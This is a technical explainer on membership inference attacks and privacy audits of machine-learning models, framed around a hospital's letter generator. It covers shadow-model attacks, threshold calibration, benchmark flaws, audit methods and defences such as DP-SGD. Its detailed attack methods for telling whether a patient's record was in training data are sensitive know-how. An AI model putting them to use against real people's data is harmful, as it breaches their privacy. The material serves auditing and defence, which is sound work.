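The hospital might not let outsiders query its generator, and instead use it privately to write thousands of artificial letters and release only those, on the grounds that none of them describes a real patient. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a release still reveals who was in the training data.

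They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on film reviews or news articles and planted canaries, test records that an auditor adds to the training data to see whether an attack can find them. Each of 1,000 canaries had a 50% chance of inclusion, and the included ones appeared 12 times. The fine-tuned model then generated a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The attacker saw only this dataset, and scored each canary as follows:

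1. Count which words follow which in the synthetic text, and use the counts to calculate how probable the canary is.
2. Fine-tune four shadow models, two with the canary and two without, and have each generate its own synthetic dataset.
3. Calculate the canary's probability in the same way from each of these datasets, and divide the result from the first step by the average.

With canaries taken from the same source as the rest of the data, the attack on synthetic text had an AUC of 0.74 on film reviews and 0.68 on news, compared with 0.91 and 0.99 for an attacker who could query the model. Meeus and colleagues varied the number of copies of each canary and found that it had to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model. With 16 copies, the attack on synthetic text found 10% of film-review canaries and 4% of news canaries at a false-positive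 rate of 1%.

These figures are close to the worst case because the shadow models were trained on all of the target's data except the canaries. An auditor at the hospital could arrange this, but an outsider could not.

The evidence of this leak is a slight shift in how often ordinary words occur together, so searching the released letters for copied sentences would not reveal it. A 50-word canary has 49 pairs of neighbouring words. On average, 29.6 of these pairs appeared somewhere in the synthetic text if the model had trained on the canary, and 28.0 if it had not. Runs of eight words from the canary almost never appeared in either case.

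Different records are most at risk when the attacker sees only synthetic text. When an attacker can query the model, more unusual canaries are easier to detect. In the synthetic text, highly unusual canaries were almost undetectable, with the AUC falling towards 0.5, because a model asked for ordinary film reviews rarely produces anything like them. A letter about a rare disorder could therefore be safer in a synthetic release than a fairly typical one. Meeus and colleagues also tried canaries that begin like normal text and end unusually, so that the model would memorise them and also start writing something similar. For film reviews this raised the best AUC from 0.74 to 0.76, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the attack found 7% of these canaries, compared with 10% of the ordinary ones.

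## Setting thresholds and judging a reported success

An attack gives the patient's letter a score. The investigator then has to decide how high a score should count as a flag and how much to trust a flag. Four checks help with both decisions, and readers can look for them in a published result.

1. Hold out one shadow model as a pretend target and test the attack on it.
2. Set the threshold on shadow models only, because an outsider has no labelled records from the target.
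3. Report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, not accuracy alone.
4. Convert the result to precision at a realistic prevalence.

### Rehearsing on a pretend target

The investigator knows which letters each shadow generator trained on, so any of these generators can stand in for the hospital's. They build the attack with all but one, run it on the remaining one, and count the hits and false alarms. The remaining generator must play no part in building the attack, because the attack could otherwise learn its quirks and the count would be too favourable.

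A single rehearsal can also succeed by luck. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, a second 2026 study from the group that recalculated the CIFAR-100 precision, Jebreel and three colleagues trained 256 image classifiers and attacked each in turn, using the other 255 as shadow models. This takes no extra training and shows how much the result varies between targets that differ only by chance.

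A pretend target usually resembles the shadow models more than the real target does, which is why Hisamoto and colleagues' classifiers did well on pretend targets but failed on the real system. A harder test uses a pretend target that deliberately differs, such as one trained for twice as many passes over its letters as the other shadow generators.

### Setting the threshold without the target's answers

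In most published tests, researchers choose the threshold after scoring the target, using the true membership labels to pick the value that exactly 0.1% of non-members exceed. This measures how well the scores separate members from non-members, but an outsider doesn't have the target's labels. The outsider has to find that value on each shadow model, where membership is known, and apply the median to the target.

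Jebreel and colleagues compared the two approaches using LiRA on CIFAR-10. The borrowed thresholds worked well on badly overfitted classifiers, where intended false-positive rates of 0.1% and 0.001% resulted in average actual rates of 0.101% and 0.002%. On classifiers trained with the usual measures against overfitting, the averages were 0.189% and 0.033%, so the stricter threshold produced 33 times as many false positives as intended.

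That average of 0.033% is misleading, because the standard deviation across targets was 0.466 percentage points. A single target in 256 could produce both figures, if the threshold wrongly flagged about 7% of its non-members and worked properly on the other 255 targets. An outsider has only one target and can't tell from its scores alone whether the threshold fails on it.

Jebreel and colleagues attribute the failures to overlap between members' and non-members' scores. The more the scores overlap, the more extreme the threshold has to be, so it depends on a few extreme records that change from one model to the next.

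### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose one attack finds 5% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 52.5%, which looks like guessing. Another attack finds 75% of members and wrongly flags 25% of non-members, for an accuracy of 75%. If 1 record in 100 is a member, about a third of the records flagged by the first attack are members, compared with only 3% of those flagged by the second.

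AUC can mislead in the same way. On the overfitted CIFAR-10 classifiers, an attack using the loss alone had a higher AUC than offline LiRA (0.600 versus 0.556). But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss attack found 0.1% of members, no better than guessing, while offline LiRA found 3.3%.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to producing synthetic data with formal privacy guarantees, also recommends the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, and gives 1% as an example. Even 1% is lenient when members are rare. If 1 record in 100 is a member, an attack that finds every member at a 1% false-positive rate would still be wrong about half of the records it flags.

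The number of non-members in the test limits how low a false-alarm rate the researchers can support. If an attack makes no false alarms on 1,000 non-members, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since an attack with that rate would make no false alarms in such a test about 5% of the time.

### Converting to precision

With prevalence written as π, the conversion is:

precision = (π × true-positive rate) / (π × true-positive rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

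The table applies it to 100,000 letters and an attack that finds 5% of members.

| Members among the letters | False-positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 2,500 | 50 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 495 | 9% |

The first two rows describe the same attack on the same model. In the third, a mismatch between the shadow models and the target has raised the real false-positive rate to 0.5%, which lowers precision from 34% to 9%. The investigator, who is testing only one letter, would see no sign of this because a flag looks the same in every row.

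A quicker method is to divide the true-positive rate by the false-positive rate. The ratio here is 50, so a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 50, and odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 1 to 2. For a flag to be right 95% of the time at the same prevalence, the ratio would have to be about 1,900. An attack that finds 5% of members would then need a false-positive rate below 0.003%.

The investigator has to estimate the prevalence from outside knowledge. If the hospital wrote 300,000 discharge letters in the relevant years and trained on 3,000 of them, the prevalence is 1%. An investigator who knows that the hospital trained on every letter from the patient's clinic has little need for the attack. When the prevalence is unknown, Jebreel and colleagues recommend trying several plausible values.

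Their own results for online LiRA on CIFAR-10, with thresholds borrowed from shadow models, show how prevalence and a misplaced threshold combine:

| Classifiers | Intended false-positive rate | Precision if 50% are members | Precision if 10% are members | Precision if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Trained to limit overfitting | 0.001% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
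| Overfitted | 0.1% | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| Trained to limit overfitting | 0.1% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |

These figures average the precision of 256 targets, each with equal weight, so a single target with very many false flags barely affects them. Pooling all the flags instead would cut the 66.5% in the second row to about 6%.

With the threshold set from the target's own scores, precision at the stricter setting was 100% at every prevalence. This result is an artefact of the test's size. Each target had about 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of 25,000 is less than one, so the threshold had to be above every non-member's score.

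*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) describes a step that an attacker can add to an existing attack, including LiRA, to limit the expected share of flagged records that are non-members. The step adds only 0.01 seconds for 7,000 records. But it relies on an estimate of how non-members score, which can be wrong if the shadow model doesn't match the target model.

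### Whether the same records come up again

An attack can also have a sound average result but flag different individuals each time it is run. Jebreel and colleagues ran their whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seeds, and listed the images that online LiRA flagged in each run at an intended false-positive rate of 0.001%. Any two lists had about half of their combined images in common. Across all 12 runs, the attack flagged 4,833 different images at least once, but only 367 (7.6%) every time. At an intended rate of 0.1%, it flagged 15.2% every time. When they also varied the architecture and training, agreement fell to 2.5%.

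The attack's ranking of the images was much steadier. Across all 50,000 images, rankings from two repeats had an average correlation of 0.83. To compare rankings with thresholds fairly, the researchers took the top 2.24% of each ranking, which put 368 images on all 12 lists, almost the same number as the threshold did. The lists then covered only 2,280 different images, less than half as many as with the threshold. Most images that made the top 1% in one repeat but missed it in another had not moved far, and 70% were still in the top 3%.

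An auditor can therefore use LiRA to decide which records to protect first, if they take a large group from the top of the ranking. A single flag at a strict threshold is much weaker evidence. The flagged people may still be at risk despite the instability, because a hospital releases one particular generator, and that generator may well have memorised their letters.

These experiments used only image and purchase-record classifiers. Hayes and colleagues found similar instability for single texts in language models.

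### Non-members written after the cut-off

All of these checks assume that the test's members and non-members come from the same source. Many tests on large language models, including WikiMIA, violate this assumption by using texts written after the model's training data ends as non-members. Researchers do this because developers don't publish their training data.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how this affects the results. They ran five attacks on Pythia models, first with members and non-members from the Pile's own training and test sets, then with Wikipedia texts from the Pile as members and texts from Wikipedia articles created in or after August 2023 as non-members. The table gives the AUC for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

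| Attack | Non-members from the Pile's test set | Non-members from later articles |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Loss compared with another public model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The target model was the same in both columns. Later texts mention new people, events and terms, and share fewer phrases with the training data. In scientific papers from the Pile's test set, 39.3% of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training set. For papers posted in August 2020, just after the Pile's collection ended, the figure was 22.7%.

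The damage is worse for thresholds. Duan and colleagues set thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of the later Wikipedia articles, but when they applied them to ordinary non-members from the Pile, the false-positive rate rose to between 7.5% and 10.3%, depending on the attack. With scientific papers it rose to between 2.5% and 9.4%. The error favours the accuser, because later texts are harder for the model to predict, so a threshold strict enough for them is too lenient for ordinary non-members. A hospital investigator who sets the threshold on letters written years after the generator was built would make the same mistake.

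The word classifier that beat the best attack on WikiMIA was one of several "blind" baselines, which use only the text and never query the model. Das and colleagues built them for eight published test sets, and on each set a baseline beat the best reported attack. On WikiMIA, even checking whether a text mentions a date from 2023 or later beat that attack, finding 52.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%.

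Removing the obvious differences didn't solve the problem. One test set used books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, and matched members and non-members by publication date. But the library had changed the links in its standard preface from ".htm" to ".html" between the two collections. Using such small differences, a blind baseline found 55.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the best attack found 18.8%. Without the preface, the baseline still found 16.6%. In another set, the members and non-members were scientific papers written a month apart. The blind baseline found 2.7% of members and the best attack 2.5%, so the baseline was only slightly ahead, but the attack also found few members.

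These results show that the tests can't determine whether the attacks got any information from the models. A reader can check whether the researchers ran a blind baseline on the same data and, if so, by how much the attack beat it.

A better solution is to test on models whose developers split the data at random. The Pile has an official test set, and DataComp-LM, a newer collection, offers language models trained on random samples of up to 15.7 trillion tokens. Das and colleagues warn that DataComp-LM's developers filtered those samples before training, so a researcher has to apply the same filter to the non-members.

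Filtering only one group can bring the flaw back. Duan and colleagues found AUCs below 0.6 in every part of the Pile except computer code, where the best attack reached about 0.7. They suspect the exception arose because they had removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. Code is so repetitive that mostly unusual files remained. When they removed every non-member article in PubMed Central that shared more than 20% of its seven-word sequences with the training data, the AUC of an attack using only the loss rose from 0.506 to 0.780, although the model had not changed.

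### Can membership inference prove that a model trained on someone's text?

Authors, news publishers and artists have sued AI companies for training on their work, and several researchers have suggested using membership inference as evidence. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that it can't provide such evidence for large commercial models.

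To convince a judge, the accuser must show that the result would be unlikely if the developer had not used the text. The relevant false-positive rate is therefore how often the attack would still flag a model trained on everything except that text. Measuring this rate requires training such models, but the accuser doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway. LiRA's shadow models are an attempt to sample these models, and they work in a laboratory because the researchers know everything else about the training.

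Zhang and colleagues reject three common substitutes:

- **Testing the attack on other texts that the model can't have trained on.** Besides the problem with dates, this measures the wrong rate. Suppose that half of all models that never saw a certain letter give it a low loss by chance, while every other unseen letter always gets a high loss. A test on the other letters finds no false alarms, but the real false-positive rate for this letter is 50%.
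- **Using texts from just before and just after the cut-off.** This reduces the difference between the groups, but works only for texts from that short period. The developer may also have collected that source a year earlier, in which case none of the texts are members.
- **Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts.** Publication changes the rest of the training data. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have written about "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the novels would still find "Harry Potter" more likely, because it has read reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles.

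Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. In their view, the attacks can detect that a model memorised a group of similar records, but not which ones it trained on. With discharge letters, an attack could confuse two patients who have the same rare disorder. A company accused by an auditor could show the judge how often the attack wrongly flags similar non-members.

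Duan and colleagues found that attacks can also miss member texts that have been slightly altered. They replaced 5% of the words in member texts with words of similar meaning and tested them at a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary non-members. The attacks flagged only 0.5% to 3.0% of the altered texts. If the investigator's copy of the letter differs slightly from the version the hospital used, the attack could easily miss it.

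### Evidence that needs preparation

Planted text avoids the need to retrain anything. Before publishing a page, its owner draws a random string, such as a nine-digit number, and hides it in the page. Later they rank that string by the model's loss against other strings they could have drawn. If the model never trained on the planted string, its losses can't depend on which string the owner drew. Only 10 of 1,000 candidates can be in the top 10, so the planted one has at most a 1% chance of being there. In general, the false-positive rate is at most k/N for a place in the top k of N candidates.

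The owner must have chosen the string at random and planted it before the developer collected the data, and must be able to prove both. The string must also be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, object that planting strings does not help with models that already exist, and that a developer's software could learn to remove such strings.

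Their alternative uses random strings already in the data, such as shortened web links, cryptocurrency addresses and hashes (fixed-length codes that software computes to identify files). Because the rules that generate these strings are public, an auditor can make as many new ones as needed and rank the real string among them. Rossi and colleagues found tens of thousands of such strings in public training collections. In tests on open models with known training data, they could tell which datasets the developers had used, and they made no false accusations.

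The method doesn't require planting strings, but the disputed data must already contain suitable ones. Discharge letters would qualify if the hospital printed a randomly generated code on each one and left it in the training text. Numbers assigned in sequence would not work, because the alternatives wouldn't be equally likely. If a hash also appears on other websites, a high rank shows that the model was trained on it, but not that it came from the accuser's copy.

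Watermarking spreads the random signal through the whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the owner uses a language model to write text that slightly favours words from one list. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the preference, and Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that it can be detected when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. The owner must generate the text with the watermark, so the method can't be used on letters that doctors have already written.

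Extraction needs no preparation. If a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long and distinctive passage word for word, coincidence is unlikely to be the explanation. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, which assumes that all continuations are about equally likely. Nobody can count those continuations exactly, but for 50 words of ordinary prose they far outnumber the prompts anyone could try. Extraction works only when the model has memorised the passage well enough to reproduce it.

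Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference where the tester controls the training data, such as when researchers evaluate a defence. The hospital's own auditor has this control. They can fine-tune the public base model many times on the same letters, leaving out the patient's letter, and count how often the attack still flags it. The outside investigator can repeat the fine-tuning too, but only on letters from elsewhere. They can measure the false-positive rate for generators trained on those letters, but would then have to persuade a court that the hospital's generator behaves the same way.

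## Reducing the leakage and testing the defence

A hospital that finds that its generator is leaking can restrict what the service returns or change how it trains the model. Restricting the output takes less work because it needs no retraining.

### Limiting the output

Shokri and colleagues tried both approaches on small neural networks they had trained themselves, then ran their original shadow-model attack on each. Half of the tested records were members, so random guessing would score 0.50. The table gives the results for the purchase data and the Texas hospital stays, both with 100 classes.

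| Defence | Purchases: model's accuracy | Purchases: attack's accuracy | Hospital: model's accuracy | Hospital: attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Return only the three highest probabilities | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Round probabilities to one decimal place | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Flatten the probabilities (temperature of 20) | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
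| Return only the top label | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Moderate L2 regularisation | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Strong L2 regularisation | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Rounding barely helped, probably because these models were so overconfident on their training records that even one decimal place revealed it. Returning only the top label was the most effective output filter, but it did not stop the attack. With that filter in place, the attack on the purchase data flagged 99% of members and about 66% of non-members. The model classified 66% of new records correctly, so the attack probably did little more than flag every record that the model got right.

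The equivalent for the hospital's generator is to return text without probabilities. This helps only somewhat, because attacks that sample the generator's text can still work, and it gives no protection if someone obtains a copy of the model.

### Training against overfitting

On the purchase data, a moderate L2 penalty, which grows with the squares of the parameters, weakened the attack and made the model more accurate, because the undefended model had overfitted badly. A stronger penalty left the attack little better than guessing, but on the hospital data it cut the model's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.35.

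Jebreel and colleagues combined several measures of this kind in their 2026 tests of LiRA. They trained on rotated, recoloured and mixed images, increased the penalty on large parameters, and used dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training. In a third set of models they added transfer learning, starting from a network already trained on a large public image collection. The last column shows the share of members that the strongest version of LiRA found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with the threshold set on the target's own scores.

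| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on new data | Test loss ÷ training loss | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | As in the original LiRA tests | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | With transfer learning too | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | As in the original LiRA tests | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Against overfitting | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
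| CIFAR-100 | With transfer learning too | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Purchases, 100 styles | As in the original LiRA tests | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| Purchases, 100 styles | Against overfitting | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% |

The measures against overfitting raised accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by one to two points on the other two datasets. The transfer-learning models also used a newer architecture, which may explain some of their advantage.

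The hospital already uses transfer learning, since it starts from a public base model, but fine-tuned language models can still leak heavily. Jebreel and colleagues tested only classifiers and warn that generative models may behave differently. For text models, fewer training passes over the letters reduce leakage. LoRA can also reduce it, as Ilić and colleagues found with GPT-2, though LoRA models that train for longer leak more.

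### Differential privacy and its bound

None of these measures guarantees anything about an attack that nobody has tried yet. Differential privacy does. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × P[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

Let D be the hospital's letters including the patient's, and D′ the same letters without it. Choose any attack, and let S be all the models on which it would answer "member" for this letter. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

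true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The argument does not depend on how the attack works, so the bound holds for any number of shadow models and even for an attacker who knows all the other letters.

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack can find at most 2.718 × 0.1% + 0.001%, or about 0.27%, of members. If 1 in 100 of the tested letters is a member, a flag raises the probability of membership from 1% to at most 2.7%. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, and the limit at the same false-positive rate is about 298%. Because this is above 100%, it doesn't restrict the attack.

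Both rates refer to repeated training runs on the same letters, with and without this one, so the bound protects each patient individually.

The δ term allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails. A procedure that published each person's data with probability 1 in 10,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0001. With 5,000 people in the dataset, it would expose at least one of them 39% of the time. Sensible values of δ are therefore much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

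The usual way to get the guarantee is an algorithm called DP-SGD. In ordinary training, each text in a batch produces a gradient, the change to the parameters that would lower the loss on that text. DP-SGD shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds the gradients together, and adds random noise scaled to that length. The fixed length limits how much any one text can affect the update, and the noise hides much of the remaining effect.

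### What privacy costs a language model

Song and Shmatikov tested their audit on a next-word predictor trained with differential privacy on comments from 5,000 Reddit users. The guarantee covered everything a person had written, with ε = 4.129 and δ = 0.0001. The audit's scores fell to about 0.5, the same as guessing. An ordinary model trained on 5,000 people would probably have leaked, since the audit still had an AUC of about 0.9 against one trained on 4,000. But the private model predicted only 15% of words correctly, compared with 20% for an ordinary model trained on 100 people.

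At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the privacy guarantee would have allowed an attack to find up to 6.2% of members, and this audit found far fewer. The private model ranked almost every word in the less common half of the vocabulary around 3,000th out of 5,000, in both training text and new text. The audit depended on these rare words, which the model had hardly learned to predict. That would be a serious fault in a hospital's text generator if it had to write the names of unusual drugs.

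Recent tests start from a pretrained model, which can already predict ordinary text. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) fine-tuned two small models for one pass over two collections of clinical notes, with and without DP-SGD. Their attack takes the words to which the fine-tuned model assigns the lowest probability and counts how many are more probable than under the base model.

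| Fine-tuning data | Model | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asclepius (synthetic clinical notes) | GPT-2 | 0.568 | 0.501 |
| Asclepius | Qwen-3-0.6B | 0.731 | 0.496 |
| Augmented Clinical Notes | GPT-2 | 0.698 | 0.511 |
| Augmented Clinical Notes | Qwen-3-0.6B | 0.884 | 0.500 |

These runs used ε = 100, at which the bound guarantees no useful protection because e^100 has 44 digits. Clipping and noise stopped the attack in practice, but a stronger attack might succeed. Jawad and colleagues call this test preliminary and base their argument on further runs with much tighter clipping and ε between 1 and 8.

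A model that has learned nothing can also give an AUC of 0.5, so the AUC needs to be reported with a measure of quality. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning lowered the perplexity of Pythia-2.8B on unseen text by between 3% and 34%, depending on the dataset. The hospital should measure how much of that improvement remains after private training on its own letters. If the private generator predicts unseen letters no better than the public base model does, the hospital has gained nothing from the training.

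Measured leakage can also vary considerably at the same ε. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares nine variants of private training by planting canaries and measuring how many words the model's outputs share with them. With Mistral-7B at ε = 0.5, the overlap ranged from 0.01 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that overlap may be chance, since two texts can share words without memorisation.

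### Testing a defence fairly

To test a defence, an auditor has to train the shadow models with the same defence. Suppose a defence keeps the training loss from falling far, so that text A has an average loss of 2.45 in models trained with it and 2.60 in models trained without it, with a spread of 0.05 in both groups. The defended target gives it a loss of 2.45. Against these shadow models, the LiRA ratio is 90, strong evidence of membership. Against the undefended shadow models from the earlier example, whose averages were 2.0 and 2.6, the ratio is 0.14 and the letter looks like a non-member. An auditor who reused the old shadow models would conclude that the defence works. (The losses are invented.)

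Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-examined five defences for image classifiers with attacks adapted to each, and found that the standard evaluations had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten. The adaptation depends on the defence:

- HAMP replaces the model's confidence with random values in the same order. This disrupts attacks on the loss, but an attacker can use the predicted label instead.
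- Self-supervised learning trains most of the network without labels and adds a simple classifier at the end. An attack on the final classifier can miss what the earlier stage memorised.
- Another defence trains the released model only on synthetic images. The images look nothing like the private ones, but Aerni and colleagues warn that appearance is poor evidence of privacy. The shifts in word pairs that gave away members in synthetic text are a similar case.

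The other main problem was that averages over a dataset hid the risk to individual examples. Aerni and colleagues trained 20,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure the risk to each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found about 4% of members overall, but it detected the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. They also describe an absurd defence that publishes whether one chosen person is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. This defence passes the usual tests and scores better on larger datasets.

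Training 20,000 models to test every defence is impractical, so researchers use canaries that imitate the most vulnerable records. For ordinary image classifiers, these are images with random wrong labels.

1. Choose 500 canaries and train 64 models with the defence, putting each canary in the training data of a random half of the models. All the other records go into every model.
2. Take each model in turn as the target and use the other 63 as shadow models.
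3. Count hits and false alarms on the canaries only. This gives 32,000 decisions, about 16,000 of them on non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows 16 false alarms.

The canaries also have to suit the defence. For example, mislabelling an example doesn't make it a better canary if the training stage ignores labels. For the hospital's generator, unusual letters would be good canaries if outsiders can query the model, but fairly typical ones would be better if the hospital releases only synthetic text. Fine-tuning 64 small generators should be feasible.

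A new defence should also beat DP-SGD at the same model quality. Published comparisons often use a version of DP-SGD with strong privacy and poor accuracy, which makes almost any alternative look good. Aerni and colleagues compared five defences with DP-SGD. None of the original evaluations of those defences had included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for high accuracy and accepted a guarantee that means nothing in practice, since getting above 91% takes an ε of more than 100 million. All the models in their comparison reached at least 88%, and DP-SGD leaked less than all five defences.

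### Monitoring without shadow models

A hospital that retrains its generator every month may not want to fine-tune 64 shadow models each time. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, use the target model's losses on its training data and on held-out data to estimate how well LiRA would do. Only the developer can use the method, because it needs the training records.

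One test for image classifiers sets a loss threshold that only 0.1% of training records exceed, then measures the share of held-out records above it. Held-out records include many hard cases with high losses. If the training data have almost none, training must have lowered the loss on similar records, and those are the ones LiRA finds. A straight line fitted across 10 architectures and 4 datasets converted this share into an estimate of LiRA's true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives, with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. The error was 8.6 points using the gap between training and test accuracy, and 4.6 points using RMIA with two shadow models.

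Language models don't show this pattern. Their loss distributions for members and non-members have nearly the same shape, so Dodd and colleagues use the AUC of the plain loss attack. On five GPT-2-style models with 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, the typical error was 1.8 points. An error of that size is small enough to rank models that leak a lot, but it is larger than the 1.4% of members that LiRA found in the small GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia sentences. The estimate also applies to the whole model, so it doesn't identify the patients at risk.

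Jebreel and colleagues suggest a simpler warning sign, the ratio of test loss to training loss. Across 41 configurations of their classifiers, LiRA found more members as this ratio rose, and models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. That cut-off would be unsafe for text. After Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on Wikipedia text, its perplexity was 8.82 on members and 8.84 on non-members, a loss ratio of 1.001, yet attacks that compare such a model with its public base can still find members. Dodd and colleagues trained their GPT-2 models from scratch, so their method may also miss this kind of leak in a fine-tuned generator.

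Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, tried to predict leakage from a model's weights alone. Their work is meant for secure research facilities, which must check many models before releasing them. One of their measures is the stable rank of each layer's weight matrix, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. It is roughly the number of independent directions that the layer uses. They trained 44 small networks on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a table of numerical data, and attacked them using LiRA with 64 shadow models. The rank correlation between stable rank and LiRA's AUC was 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 on the tabular data, compared with 0.68 and 0.54 for the gap between training and test accuracy.

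The prediction was much worse for confident identifications. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the correlation with stable rank was 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and −0.44 on the other dataset. Combining a different spectral measure with the accuracy gap explained only 19% and 16% of the variation. Preen and Smith suspect that stable rank mostly reflects the size of the network. They did not test transformers or text. A fine-tuned generator would probably be a harder case, because most of the structure in its weights comes from the public base model rather than the hospital's letters.
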